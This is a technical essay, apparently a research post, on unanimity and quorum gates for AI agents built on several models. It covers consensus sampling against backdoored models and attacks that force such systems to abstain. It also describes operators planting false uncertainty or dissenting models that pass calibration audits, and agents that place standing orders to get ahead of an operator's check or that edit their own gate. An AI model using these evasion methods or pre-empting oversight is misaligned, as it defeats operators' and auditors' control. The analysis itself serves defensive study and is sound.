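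Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones. Groups agreed less often, mainly because they ran out of time, and they seldom settled on an invalid result. The low number of invalid results is weak evidence that hostile agents can't steer a group, because these agents were instructed to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number. The experiment is better evidence that hostile agents can freeze a group. Even four hostile agents out of twelve could not have kept the game going by their votes alone, so they must have stopped the honest agents from converging.

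### Quorums in place of unanimity

A designer can remove the single veto by requiring only $q$ of the $n$ models to favour an offer. Suppose $f$ models are hostile. They can't block an offer that every honest model favours if $q \leq n - f$, and they can't force through one that every honest model opposes if $q > f$. Both hold when

$$f < q \leq n - f.$$

With seven models and a quorum of five, the agent can tolerate two corrupted models, whether they vote to accept an offer or to block it. If all seven must agree, it can tolerate six corrupted models that vote to accept an offer, but none that vote to block one.

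But a quorum protects less when the honest models disagree, which they often do. Two of the reservoir models already favour C, so with a quorum of five an attacker needs to corrupt only three others instead of five. The agent can also make a mistake without any attack. An offer worth (6, -3) has an expected value of -0.3 at a flood probability of 0.30 and a positive one under the other six models. An agent with a quorum of six accepts it, even though the 0.30 model is honest and may be right. The quorum rule treats a corrupted model the same as a lone model that is right about something the others missed. Replacing unanimity with a quorum also removes the protection against a proposer who makes a series of offers, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues showed for voters.

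The requirements are stricter if the models must agree by exchanging messages, with no trusted program to count the votes. In classical theory, $N$ participants can agree despite $B$ hostile ones if $N \geq 3B + 1$. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the number of hostile agents is well below this limit. Adding standard filters, which discard the most extreme values before each update, restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. The theory guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and agents following written instructions may not carry it out.

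### Consensus sampling

Voting works when the models judge a fixed offer, but a system that writes text or draws pictures also has to produce the candidates. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method for this case. The method is meant to guard against harmful outputs that nobody can detect by inspection, such as an ordinary-looking picture that encodes a stolen card number. The model that hid the number gives that picture a much higher probability than other models do.

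The method takes $k$ models, a number $s$ of them that the operator assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds $R$. In each round, it picks a model at random and draws an output $y$ from it. It then sorts the probabilities that the $k$ models give to $y$ from smallest to largest, writing them as $p_{(1)}(y), \dots, p_{(k)}(y)$, and returns $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{(i)}(y)}.$$

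If $R$ rounds pass without an accepted output, the system abstains. An output that only one model would produce has a small numerator, so the system rarely accepts it.

For any set of harmful outputs, the chance of returning one is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This holds even if nobody can identify the harmful outputs or the safe models. In one round, the chance of returning $y$ equals the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities for $y$, which can't exceed the average probability that the $s$ safest models give it. Adding this bound over $R$ rounds gives the factor of $R$.

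The chance that one round returns something is

$$Z = \sum_y \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y),$$

so the system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. Suppose two honest models give "act" a probability of 0.9 and "wait" 0.1. A hostile third model gives both answers zero and puts all its probability on a harmful answer that the honest models would never produce.

| $s$ | $Z$ | Chance of abstaining | Harmful share of answers |
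|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no answers |
| 2 | 0.5 | $0.5^R$ | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

At $s = 1$, the setting closest to a unanimity rule, an answer passes only to the extent that every model would have given it. Kalai and colleagues remark that the safety bounds still hold here but an adversary can force abstention. At $s = 2$, the hostile model only causes delay. After five rounds, the system abstains about 3% of the time and otherwise answers "act" or "wait" in the same proportions as the honest models.

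The choice of $s$ also matters if the operator has trusted too many models. If two of the three are hostile and both put all their probability on the same harmful answer, $Z$ is again 0.5 at $s = 2$, but every answer the system gives is now harmful. At $s = 1$, the system would still only abstain.

As long as at least $s$ models are safe, the others have little room to steer the agent. Kalai and colleagues prove that the result is the same as if the safe models had produced $R$ outputs and the others had helped choose which one to return or whether to abstain. With four rounds, there are at most five possible results, counting abstention. A hostile model can still favour one safe output over another, much as the corrupted reservoir model steers the agent from A to B.

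In one experiment, an image model generated pictures for 30 short descriptions. Two sources produced ordinary pictures. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each of its pictures, and a decoder recovered the number every time. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the descriptions with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

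The two ordinary sources were the same model, and the hostile source gave zero probability to every picture except its own, so the set-up closely matches the example above. Given the small sample, the results are consistent with the formula's predicted abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%. The experiment therefore confirms the calculation in favourable conditions. Different language models may give almost no probability to each other's long answers, and the system could then abstain most of the time even without an attack. Short answers, such as "approve" or "refuse", avoid much of this problem.

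### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often, and proposes a version that always answers, called Reliable Consensus Sampling. The first $R$ rounds are the same, except that the system keeps the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it shortlists up to $s$ outputs that came closest to passing. It scores each of these by adding up the $n - s$ largest probabilities that the $n$ models gave it, and returns the one with the highest score.

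Let $\mu(U)$ be the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ the chance that this last step returns something harmful. The risk is then at most

$$R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U).$$

The second term is the old chance of abstaining multiplied by the chance that the forced answer is harmful. According to the paper, this term becomes negligible as $R$ grows, but how fast it shrinks depends on $Z$. If the models barely overlap, $Z$ is close to zero and the term stays large for any practical number of rounds.

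In the example with one hostile model, two rounds and $s = 2$, consensus sampling abstains 25% of the time and never gives the harmful answer. The new version gives the harmful answer about 22% of the time. Most of the rejected outputs come from the hostile model, and the last step favours its answer because the model assigns that answer probability 1. More rounds make the harmful answer less frequent, but they also reduce how often consensus sampling abstains.

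The paper's simulations show the same trade-off. The table gives the share of all requests that ended in each way.

| Hostile models | Method | Reply from a safe model | Reply from a hostile model | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
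| Colluding | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The paper reports a large gain in safety because it measures safety by how many replies come from safe models, which counts an abstention as a failure. Replies from hostile models roughly double in both conditions, but their share of the replies users receive falls from 28% to 17% with a hostile minority and from 91% to 32% with collusion.

The reliable version improves liveness at the expense of safety in the technical sense. Which figure matters more depends on what happens after an abstention. If a user would otherwise get no help and can check the reply, the reliable version may be better. For a gate that controls irreversible actions, the number of hostile actions matters more, and the original method allows about half as many.

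### Attacks on systems that abstain

Researchers had studied attacks on liveness in machine learning before consensus sampling existed. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) examines image classifiers paired with a certifier, which tries to prove that the classifier would give the same answer for every input within a small distance of the real one. If it can't, the system abstains and hands the case to a fallback, such as a person. The system thus requires unanimity across nearby inputs, so a single one that would get a different answer is enough to trigger the fallback.

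A sound certifier never gives a false guarantee, so Lorenz and colleagues tried to stop it from giving guarantees. By adding 1% manipulated training data, they reduced the share of predictions that the certifier could guarantee by up to 95 percentage points. Existing defences had little or no effect.

Later attacks targeted language models. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single planted document can make a document-search system refuse to answer a particular question. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, triggered false alarms in filters that screen requests for dangerous content. By tampering with the text around users' requests, they got one filter, Llama Guard 3, to block over 97% of harmless requests.

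A recent monitor for industrial machinery has the same weakness. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) checks a language-model agent's estimates of how long a machine will last. It sends an estimate to a person if the remaining life rises or falls faster than the machine runs, since neither is possible. On test data from jet engines, a covert attacker could turn 52.9% of healthy readings into false alarms in one step without the monitor, and 4.6% with it. But an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent could make the monitor escalate 96.1% of decisions, compared with 2.7% of ordinary readings.

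The monitor still allows some steering. An idealised attacker who changed the estimates a little at a time caused false alarms on 63.8% of healthy readings, because each accepted estimate became part of the history used to judge the next. Arunkumar and colleagues tested no defence against forced escalation, though they say it is easy to detect. They calibrate the monitor to escalate at most 5% of a normal machine's readings on average, so a much higher rate across many machines suggests an attack. Checking the rate would help against an attacker who blocks everything, but one who only needs to stop the reservoir agent from lowering the water before a single flood would hardly change the average.

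Adjusting how readily a system abstains doesn't remove the problem. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that enlarging the set of inputs on which a classifier abstains lowers its error under attack but raises its ordinary error, whichever inputs the designer adds. This follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, which count abstaining as an error on ordinary inputs but not on manipulated ones. Under those definitions, a classifier that always abstains is perfectly robust, even though abstaining is what a denial-of-service attacker wants it to do.

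*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that sees $T$ examples in turn and either predicts a label for each or abstains. Most examples can come from a fixed source, but an adversary may insert others, and the learner never finds out which are which. The labels are always correct. The learner's total error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on examples from the fixed source.

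If the learner knows what ordinary examples look like, its total error can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Without that knowledge, its total error must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ for some very simple problems. In the proof, the adversary divides the examples into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks and makes only one of them ordinary. The learner can't tell which block is ordinary, so it doesn't know when it can abstain without penalty.

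Abstention is still valuable. Earlier work showed that malicious examples, even when correctly labelled, can defeat any learner that can't abstain when the task is to find a line separating two groups of points. Edelman and Goel give a learner for this task that can abstain, and its total error over $T$ examples grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so its error per example shrinks over time. These results give the operator of a gated agent a reason to record how often each model vetoes offers in normal conditions. That record makes it easier to notice when a model suddenly starts blocking everything, though that model may also be the only one with accurate inputs.

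### When all the models agree and are wrong

Unanimous answers can be wrong even without an attacker. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from a language model and looks up more evidence if they differ. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set of expert questions, 79.0% of the immediate unanimous answers were wrong.

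All eight votes came from a single model with 8 billion parameters, so they shared its misconceptions. A model set built from copies of one model would have the same problem. Pressing for agreement doesn't help. When the eight answers differed at first and agreed only in the fourth round, 58.2% of the final answers were wrong. These were probably harder questions, but the system's instructions also pushed the answers to converge.

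Using different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts, particularly if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

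A unanimity rule would have made far fewer mistakes on those legal questions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of them, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%, while the majority was wrong on 15.7%. But the system would have given no answer whenever even one model dissented.

An attacker can look for flaws that the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker has to plant a backdoor in more than $k - s$ models, but some jailbreaks work on many models at once, so the attacker doesn't have to corrupt any of them.

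Wang and colleagues test unanimous answers by looking up evidence against them and asking the model again. Across three sets of questions, this overturned only 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, along with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. When the system also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, and answered only the more trustworthy 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, the error rate fell to 9.0%.

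The test also reduces liveness. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the opposing evidence overturned up to 28.3% of correct unanimous answers. Adding such a test to a unanimity gate would catch some shared mistakes, but it would also let anyone who can add documents to the collection break a correct agreement by planting opposing evidence.

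## Operators who manufacture doubt

Sometimes the operator wants its own agent to freeze. Suppose the reservoir's operator sells hydropower, so lowering the water early costs it money when electricity prices are high. If the operator ordered the agent to keep the water and a flood followed, it would have to answer for that order. It can avoid giving the order if the agent keeps the water because its models disagree, and it can then describe the decision as cautious.

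*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) studies manufactured doubt in systems that use a single model and abstain when its confidence is low. In the paper's example, a lender wants to avoid certain groups of applicants. Denying them openly could bring in regulators, so the lender makes its model "uncertain" about them and sends them into a convoluted review. The review can drive them away, and the lender's records show few denials.

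The paper doesn't test whether such refusals attract less scrutiny, but American lending rules give the idea some support. *Fair Lending*, a handbook from the OCC, a US bank regulator, tells examiners who check loan decisions by hand to compare denied applicants from a protected group with approved applicants from a comparison group. Applications still under review are in neither sample. A lender that denies credit must also give specific reasons, and the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, doesn't accept "incomplete application" as a reason if the lender had enough information to decide. But a lender that lacks information can send a notice asking for it, and if the applicant misses the deadline, the lender doesn't have to send any further notice, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action*.

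Regulators know about stalling. The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* list unequal processing times, and a higher share of withdrawn or incomplete applications from protected groups, as signs of possible discrimination. However, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency amended its equal-credit rules in April 2026 to remove the "effects test", which had let regulators object to a practice because of its results. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal, but an unexplained pattern of uncertainty alone probably counts for less than it did.

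### Lowering confidence without losing accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues first prove that an operator can build false uncertainty into any standard feed-forward neural network. Such a network gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The operator can choose any region defined by ranges of the inputs, such as ages 18 to 35, and add neurons that detect whether a case is in it. If it is, the neurons add a fixed amount to each answer's score. Outside the region, the network's output stays exactly the same.

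Suppose "will repay" leads "won't repay" by 3 points, which gives "will repay" a probability of 95%. Adding 2.6 points to "won't repay" cuts that to 60% without changing the prediction. But the same change would reverse the prediction for an applicant whose "will repay" score led by only 2 points. So the lemma proves that an operator can shift confidence in a chosen region, but not that predictions there will stay as accurate.

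In the practical method, Mirage, the operator trains an ordinary model further while preserving its accuracy. The training rewards correct predictions as usual, except in the chosen region, where it rewards a nearly even spread of probability that leans slightly towards the correct answer. On the loan data, the target was 60% for the correct answer and 40% for the other. The lender can still see which applicants the model expects to repay, and an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong.

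Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage on five datasets:

| Data | Targeted region | Share of data | Overall accuracy, before and after | Accuracy in region, before and after | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | a rectangle within one class | 5.3% | 97.6%, 97.6% | 100%, 100% | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.05 |
| UTKFace (guessing age) | white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.11 |
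| Credit (loan repayment) | under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.12 |
| Adult (income) | married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.19 |

The paper gives no abstention rates. The closest measure is the overlap in the last column, which compares the model's confidence inside and outside the region after the attack. An overlap of 0 means a threshold could separate the two groups completely, and 1 means their confidence is distributed identically. If this is the usual overlap of two distributions, then on the loan data the share of targeted applicants the best threshold misses and the share of other applicants it catches add up to about 12%.

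There is a limit to how far the operator can lower confidence. When the training target didn't favour the correct answer, accuracy in the loan region fell from 94% to 51%, which an accuracy check would catch. When the target strongly favoured the correct answer, accuracy held up but the overlap rose to 0.49, so a confidence threshold would also stop many applicants the lender wanted.

### Auditing the model's confidence

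The detection method, Confidential Guardian, looks for the mismatch that Mirage creates. A model is calibrated if its predictions with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. In the targeted loan region, the predictions have confidence near 60% but are right 94% of the time. The auditor runs the model on a reference dataset with known outcomes, sorts the $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. The average gap is the expected calibration error,

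$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The lender may not want to reveal its model, and the auditor can't trust confidence scores that the lender reports itself. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a claim is true, solves both problems. The lender first makes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without disclosing it. It then proves that this model produced every prediction on the reference data and that no bin's error exceeds a public tolerance. The lender could still use a different model on real applicants unless it also proves that its live decisions came from the committed model.

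| Data | ECE before | ECE after | Error in targeted bin | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.03 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | under 333 s |
| UTKFace | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 s |
| Credit | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 s |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 s |

The proof takes little computing time for small models. The 9,000 loan cases would take about an hour on a laptop, while the 4,741 faces would take an estimated 18 days.

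Calibration error rose on every dataset, but the average can still fail to reveal the attack. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 to 0.03 because no model is perfectly calibrated. At 0.03, the altered loan and income models would both pass. Testing each bin separately is better, although a bin with few cases can look miscalibrated by chance. Even in the targeted loan bin, the error was only 0.11, far below the gap of 0.34 for the targeted applicants, probably because the model was genuinely unsure about most of the applicants in that bin.

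A more careful attack might also leave less evidence in the expected calibration error (ECE). Willow trees made up 1% of the CIFAR-100 images, and changing the model's confidence on 1% of cases can raise the ECE by at most 0.02. The ECE rose by 0.116, so the extra training must have changed the model's confidence on other images too. The construction in the lemma would not affect those images.

The audit also depends on reference data that covers the targeted region. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of the region's cases from the reference data, Mirage became much harder to detect. With all of them gone, only slight underconfidence remained, probably from cases just outside the region. The loan region contains about 194 of the 9,000 reference cases, but a random sample of 500 would include only about 11. The auditor doesn't know in advance which region to cover. Having the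 lender supply the data is cheaper, but the auditor has to trust the lender to include the people it may be avoiding.

Failing a calibration audit doesn't prove misconduct, since models built in good faith are often badly calibrated. A model can also pass the audit when its doubt was unnecessary. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that calibration alone can't fix errors in how a model ranks cases. Suppose half of a group of borrowers would repay, and an ordinary model could usually tell which ones. A model that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and abstains on all of them. Its accuracy in the group is poor, but an auditor has no reason to object without knowing that better predictions were possible.

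### A planted dissenter

An operator can stop an agent that requires unanimity from acting in selected cases by adding a model that disagrees with the others only in those cases, without lowering any model's confidence. This can look like ordinary configuration, as can the operator's choice of default, and a larger set of models even looks more careful.

Suppose the operator runs the same agent at many reservoirs. 30% of storms are mild and bring a flood 10% of the time, and the other 70% are serious and bring one 45% of the time. The agent's seven original models all give mild storms a flood probability of 0.1. For serious storms they range from 0.30 to 0.60, as before. The operator adds an eighth model that gives 0.1 for mild storms and 0.45 for serious ones, except those that arrive when electricity prices are high, which are 5% of all storms. For these it also gives 0.1. Option A (the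 early drawdown) is then worth -0.8 under the eighth model, so the agent keeps the water.

An auditor could test the set as a whole. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, count a set of models $f_1, \dots, f_M$ as calibrated if there is some weighted average

$$f_\lambda(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

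that is calibrated, where the weights can change from case to case. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) has an earlier version with fixed weights. By either definition, a planted dissenter can't make a set fail. If the seven honest models pass, all eight pass, because the eighth can have a weight of zero. Adding it could even make a failing set pass. The test is meant to find sets that are too narrow to contain the truth, and in simulations with two possible outcomes it was very good at this. Freezes come from sets that are too wide.

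The auditor could instead test each model separately, applying the ECE to flood probabilities:

| Model | Largest error in a bin | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.30 in serious storms | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Honest, 0.45 in serious storms | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, 0.60 in serious storms | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Planted | 0.05 | 0.0175 |

The planted model does better than two of the honest ones. Its false forecasts share a bin with its correct forecasts for mild storms, and floods follow 15% of the forecasts in that bin, close to the stated 10%. With a tolerance of 0.03, the audit would remove the two honest models at the ends of the range and keep the planted one. The designer may have included those two because the climate is shifting and past frequencies may not hold for the next storm. Requiring every model to match the past removes much of the disagreement the set was meant to represent.

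### Testing the model where it disagrees

A better audit examines only the cases where the models disagree. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that if two models differ by more than $\epsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of cases, the outcomes must count against at least one of them. Split the disputed cases by which model gives the higher probability. One of the two parts, $S$, contains at least $\alpha/2$ of all cases. On $S$, the two models' average forecasts differ by more than $\epsilon$, so the observed frequency $v_*$ is at least $\epsilon/2$ away from one of them. For that model, with average forecast $v_i$,

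$$\mu(S)\,(v_* - v_i)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{\alpha\epsilon^2}{8},$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the share of cases in $S$.

For the reservoirs, the auditor would compare the planted model with the honest 0.45 model on the storms the operator selected, the only ones where they disagree. In 20 of these storms, the planted model predicts about 2 floods and the honest model about 9. If the auditor rejects the planted model when at least 6 of the 20 storms bring floods, it will catch the model about 94% of the time. A model that disagreed with the others but was right about the 0.1 would be rejected only about 1% of the time.

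With more models, the auditor can group cases by every model's forecast at once. Roth and colleagues describe a two-forecaster version, Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration. Grouping by all eight forecasts separates the mild storms, where every model gives 0.1, from the storms where only the planted model does, so the mild storms no longer mask its errors.

However, outcomes may be missing. Floods happen whatever the agent decides, but a lender's false veto prevents the evidence that would expose it, because no one can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. The auditor would need outcomes from elsewhere, perhaps from other lenders, or would have to approve a random sample of the vetoed applicants. Random approval may be acceptable for small loans but not for irreversible actions.

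The auditor can also test each model's influence without knowing how decisions turned out, by rerunning past decisions with each model removed in turn. If removing the eighth model changes decisions only when electricity prices are high, the auditor has reason to examine that model. A legitimate model that specialises in snowmelt could produce an equally narrow pattern, so the pattern by itself shouldn't be grounds for removal. An operator can also defeat this check by planting two models that always dissent together, since removing either one changes nothing. The auditor would then have to remove models in pairs, or in larger groups if the operator plants more. An operator can defeat a quorum rule in a similar way, by planting as many dissenters as it needs.

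All these audits need to cover the set of models the agent actually uses. The commitment in Confidential Guardian could extend to the whole set and the gate, which would stop the operator from adding the dissenting model after the audit. For eight models of similar size, this would take roughly eight times as much computation as for one.

### Too few cases to count

The outcome test needs enough disputed cases. If 5% of storms are disputed, collecting 20 disputed cases takes about 400 storms, which is realistic for an operator with many reservoirs but could take decades at a single one. At the same rate, the lender's 9,000 applicants would supply 450 disputed cases, provided their outcomes were known. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) lets the user set the smallest share of disputed cases worth testing, and an operator that knows this threshold can keep the share of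 cases it disputes below it.

Roth and colleagues also correct whichever model the outcomes count against, and repeat the test until the two models agree almost everywhere. In a unanimity gate, this removes both planted and honest disagreement wherever there are plenty of data. The models can still disagree about rare cases, which are the main reason to have a model set, and no one can tell from the outcomes there which dissent is honest.

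They discuss an imaginary person, Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts, or using whichever forecast favours Kasey. An honest lender could manage either for so few people. But a dishonest lender could use the panel as its convoluted review, and using the favourable forecast would remove the veto in exactly the cases where the models disagree.

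## Agents that shape their own future default

An agent's own choices can cause it problems, as can a veto planted by an operator. When the default is inherited, whatever the agent approves today becomes tomorrow's default, which it keeps if its models then disagree. An agent that looks ahead may therefore refuse something that every model favours today, or accept a loss to put a default in place before it needs one.

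### Voting on today's policy and tomorrow's default

Economists worked this out for legislatures, where most laws stay in force until someone changes them. In a recession, all parties may want more public spending, but fiscal conservatives may still vote against it because they expect the other side to block cuts once the economy recovers. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) shows that players in this position disagree more often than they would under a fixed status quo, and that under certain conditions they never reach an agreement.

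In the two-player version, the players choose between policies L and R in every period. Player $k$ gets $\theta_k$ from R and $-\theta_k$ from L, and $\theta_k$ changes over time. Leaving the status quo takes both votes, and the policy in force becomes the next period's status quo. Let $\delta$ be the weight a player gives to the next period relative to this one, and let $V_k(L)$ and $V_k(R)$ be what player $k$ expects from the next period onwards under each status quo. The player votes for R if

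$$\theta_k + \delta V_k(R) > -\theta_k + \delta V_k(L),$$

which means that $\theta_k$ has to exceed the cutoff

$$c_k = \frac{\delta}{2}\left[V_k(L) - V_k(R)\right].$$

A player with no stake in the next status quo has a cutoff of zero and votes for whatever it prefers today. The next status quo matters only if the players' next votes differ from each other, so a player's cutoff depends on what it expects to want in those cases. Dziuda and Loeper point out in their 2011 draft that a player who prefers R on average will still lean towards L if it wants L whenever the two players disagree.

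A symmetric case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose $\theta_i = v + \varepsilon$ and $\theta_j = -v + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a shock that hits both players and follows a standard normal distribution. Player $i$ leans towards R and player $j$ towards L, each by the same amount $c$. Their votes differ when $\varepsilon$ lies between $-(v+c)$ and $v+c$, and the cutoff formula becomes

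$$c = \delta\,(v+c)\,P(|\varepsilon| < v+c).$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, this gives:

| $v$ | Preferences differ | Votes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% of periods | 19% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 34% |
| 0.4 | 31% | practically always |

The equation can have several solutions, and the table uses the smallest, which is best for both players. In the last row, $c$ is about 7.6, and a shock large enough to overcome it practically never happens.

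The jump comes from feedback. When players lean, they disagree more often, so each status quo lasts longer and becomes more valuable to defend, which makes them lean further. Patience alone would not cause the jump, because if the amount of leaning stayed fixed, the players would eventually agree on a change and today's status quo would stop mattering.

In this symmetric case, complete gridlock requires players who are patient and far enough apart. Dziuda and Loeper prove in their 2010 draft that, for any symmetric shock shared by both players, gridlock is complete as $\delta$ approaches 1 if the players' average preferences lie on opposite sides of zero, each at least one standard deviation away. With the normal shock above, a distance from zero of more than about 0.34 is enough. They add in the published article that gridlock can occur even between players with arbitrarily similar preferences,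 if the players are patient enough.

The effect also depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority, the same median voter decides whether to adopt a policy and whether to drop it later, so that voter has no reason to protect the status quo. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) finds that the extra polarisation grows with the volatility of the environment and with the degree of consensus the rule requires, which is highest under unanimity.

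### Two models in one agent

Suppose the reservoir agent has two models, one that predicts dry weather and one that predicts wet weather. It can open a side canal, which is worth 1 today under both models. Tomorrow an open canal is worth -3 under the dry model and +3 under the wet one. A closed canal is worth 0 on either day.

| Plan | Dry model | Wet model | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
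| Open today, closed tomorrow | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| Open on both days | -2 | 4 | -2 | refused |

If the default resets to "closed" every night, the agent opens the canal today. Tomorrow its models will disagree about opening it again, so it will stay closed, and the agent will have gained 1 in total. If the default is instead whatever state the canal was in the day before, opening it today means having it open on both days, because the models will disagree tomorrow about closing it. The agent therefore leaves the canal closed and misses a gain that both models predict.

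In general, an agent that looks ahead moves from $d$ to $f$ if

$$\min_{p \in P}\left\{E_p[u(f)] - E_p[u(d)] + \delta\left[V_p(f) - V_p(d)\right]\right\} > 0,$$

where $u$ now covers only today and $V_p(x)$ is what model $p$ expects from tomorrow onwards if the agent inherits $x$. A nightly reset makes the last bracket zero. This is the same comparison that Dziuda and Loeper's players make, so the analogy holds if every model's forecast includes the agent's own future freezes and gives the future the same weight $\delta$.

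The agent opens the canal if $1 - 3\delta$ is positive, which means that $\delta$, the weight it gives tomorrow relative to today, must be less than a third. If the dispute would continue every day after tomorrow and $\delta$ is 0.95, the total loss under the dry model is 57, and the canal would have to bring in more than that today for the agent to open it.

An agent whose gate counts only today's gain avoids this paralysis, but it opens the canal to gain 1, then cannot close it because its models disagree, and ends with -2 under the dry model. The guarantee against losing through trades covers only what the gate counts, so a proposer could exploit the agent by adding a small immediate benefit to an offer with disputed long-term effects.

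The analogy is weaker in one respect, because evidence could settle the models' disagreement about what will happen but may never change what legislators want. A good forecast could do so overnight, and the agent could then close the canal if dry weather was coming. If the dry model assigns such a forecast a probability above two thirds, the agent opens the canal even with an inherited default. Each model also tends to predict that future data will support it and bring the other models' predictions closer to its own, so protecting the default matters less under that model than it does to a legislator. Dziuda and Loeper's result is therefore most relevant to disputes that the agent does not expect evidence to resolve soon.

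The models also have to disagree in a consistent direction. If the dry model predicted that opening the canal would be better in as many disputes as closing it, with equal stakes, neither default would be better under that model.

### Paying to change the default first

Foresight can also make an agent act early. In the coin bet, the models agree that accepting is worth 0.5, but once a report reveals whether the coin matched the flood, they disagree and the agent refuses, whichever result is reported. Suppose the report arrives tonight and the bet is settled tomorrow. If the agent can place the bet today as a standing order, the models' disagreement tomorrow will keep it from cancelling the order, so it would give up any amount below 0.5 to place it.

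A nightly reset has opposite effects on the canal and the bet:

| | Default resets nightly | Default is inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Canal | opens for a day, gains 1 | stays closed, gains 0 |
| Coin bet | order lapses, agent refuses after the report, gains 0 | order stands, gains 0.5 before any fee |

With the canal, the models already disagree about tomorrow, and the agent avoids being stuck with a disputed default. With the bet, the models agree now but will disagree later, and the agent wants to fix its default in advance, which it can do only while they agree. It could not buy a standing order for the rental pumps, because its models already disagree about them.

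An operator who was relying on the report to stop the bet would find that the agent had already placed the order.

The agent may also want to change the gate. Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 draft shows that when gridlock is likely, each player can prefer to give up its veto and let the other decide everything. In the symmetric case with $v = 0.4$, a player's average payoff per period under gridlock is 0.4 at best, and -0.4 if the wrong policy for that player is stuck in place. If the other player decides, the average is about 0.61, because the two agree in most periods and the policy can follow the shock.

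If the models in an agent were in the same position, all of them would approve a change that let one of them decide alone, and the default gate would allow it. *Why Not Subagents?* reached a similar conclusion about agents with incomplete preferences, but the vetoes there came from differing preferences. Here they come from the inherited default, so a designer could remove much of the incentive for such a change by altering how defaults carry over. Otherwise, the designer has to put the gate where the agent cannot edit it.

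### Baselines that move with the agent

Impact-measure researchers met the same problem when they had to decide how a baseline should change over time. Their agents receive the task reward minus a penalty,

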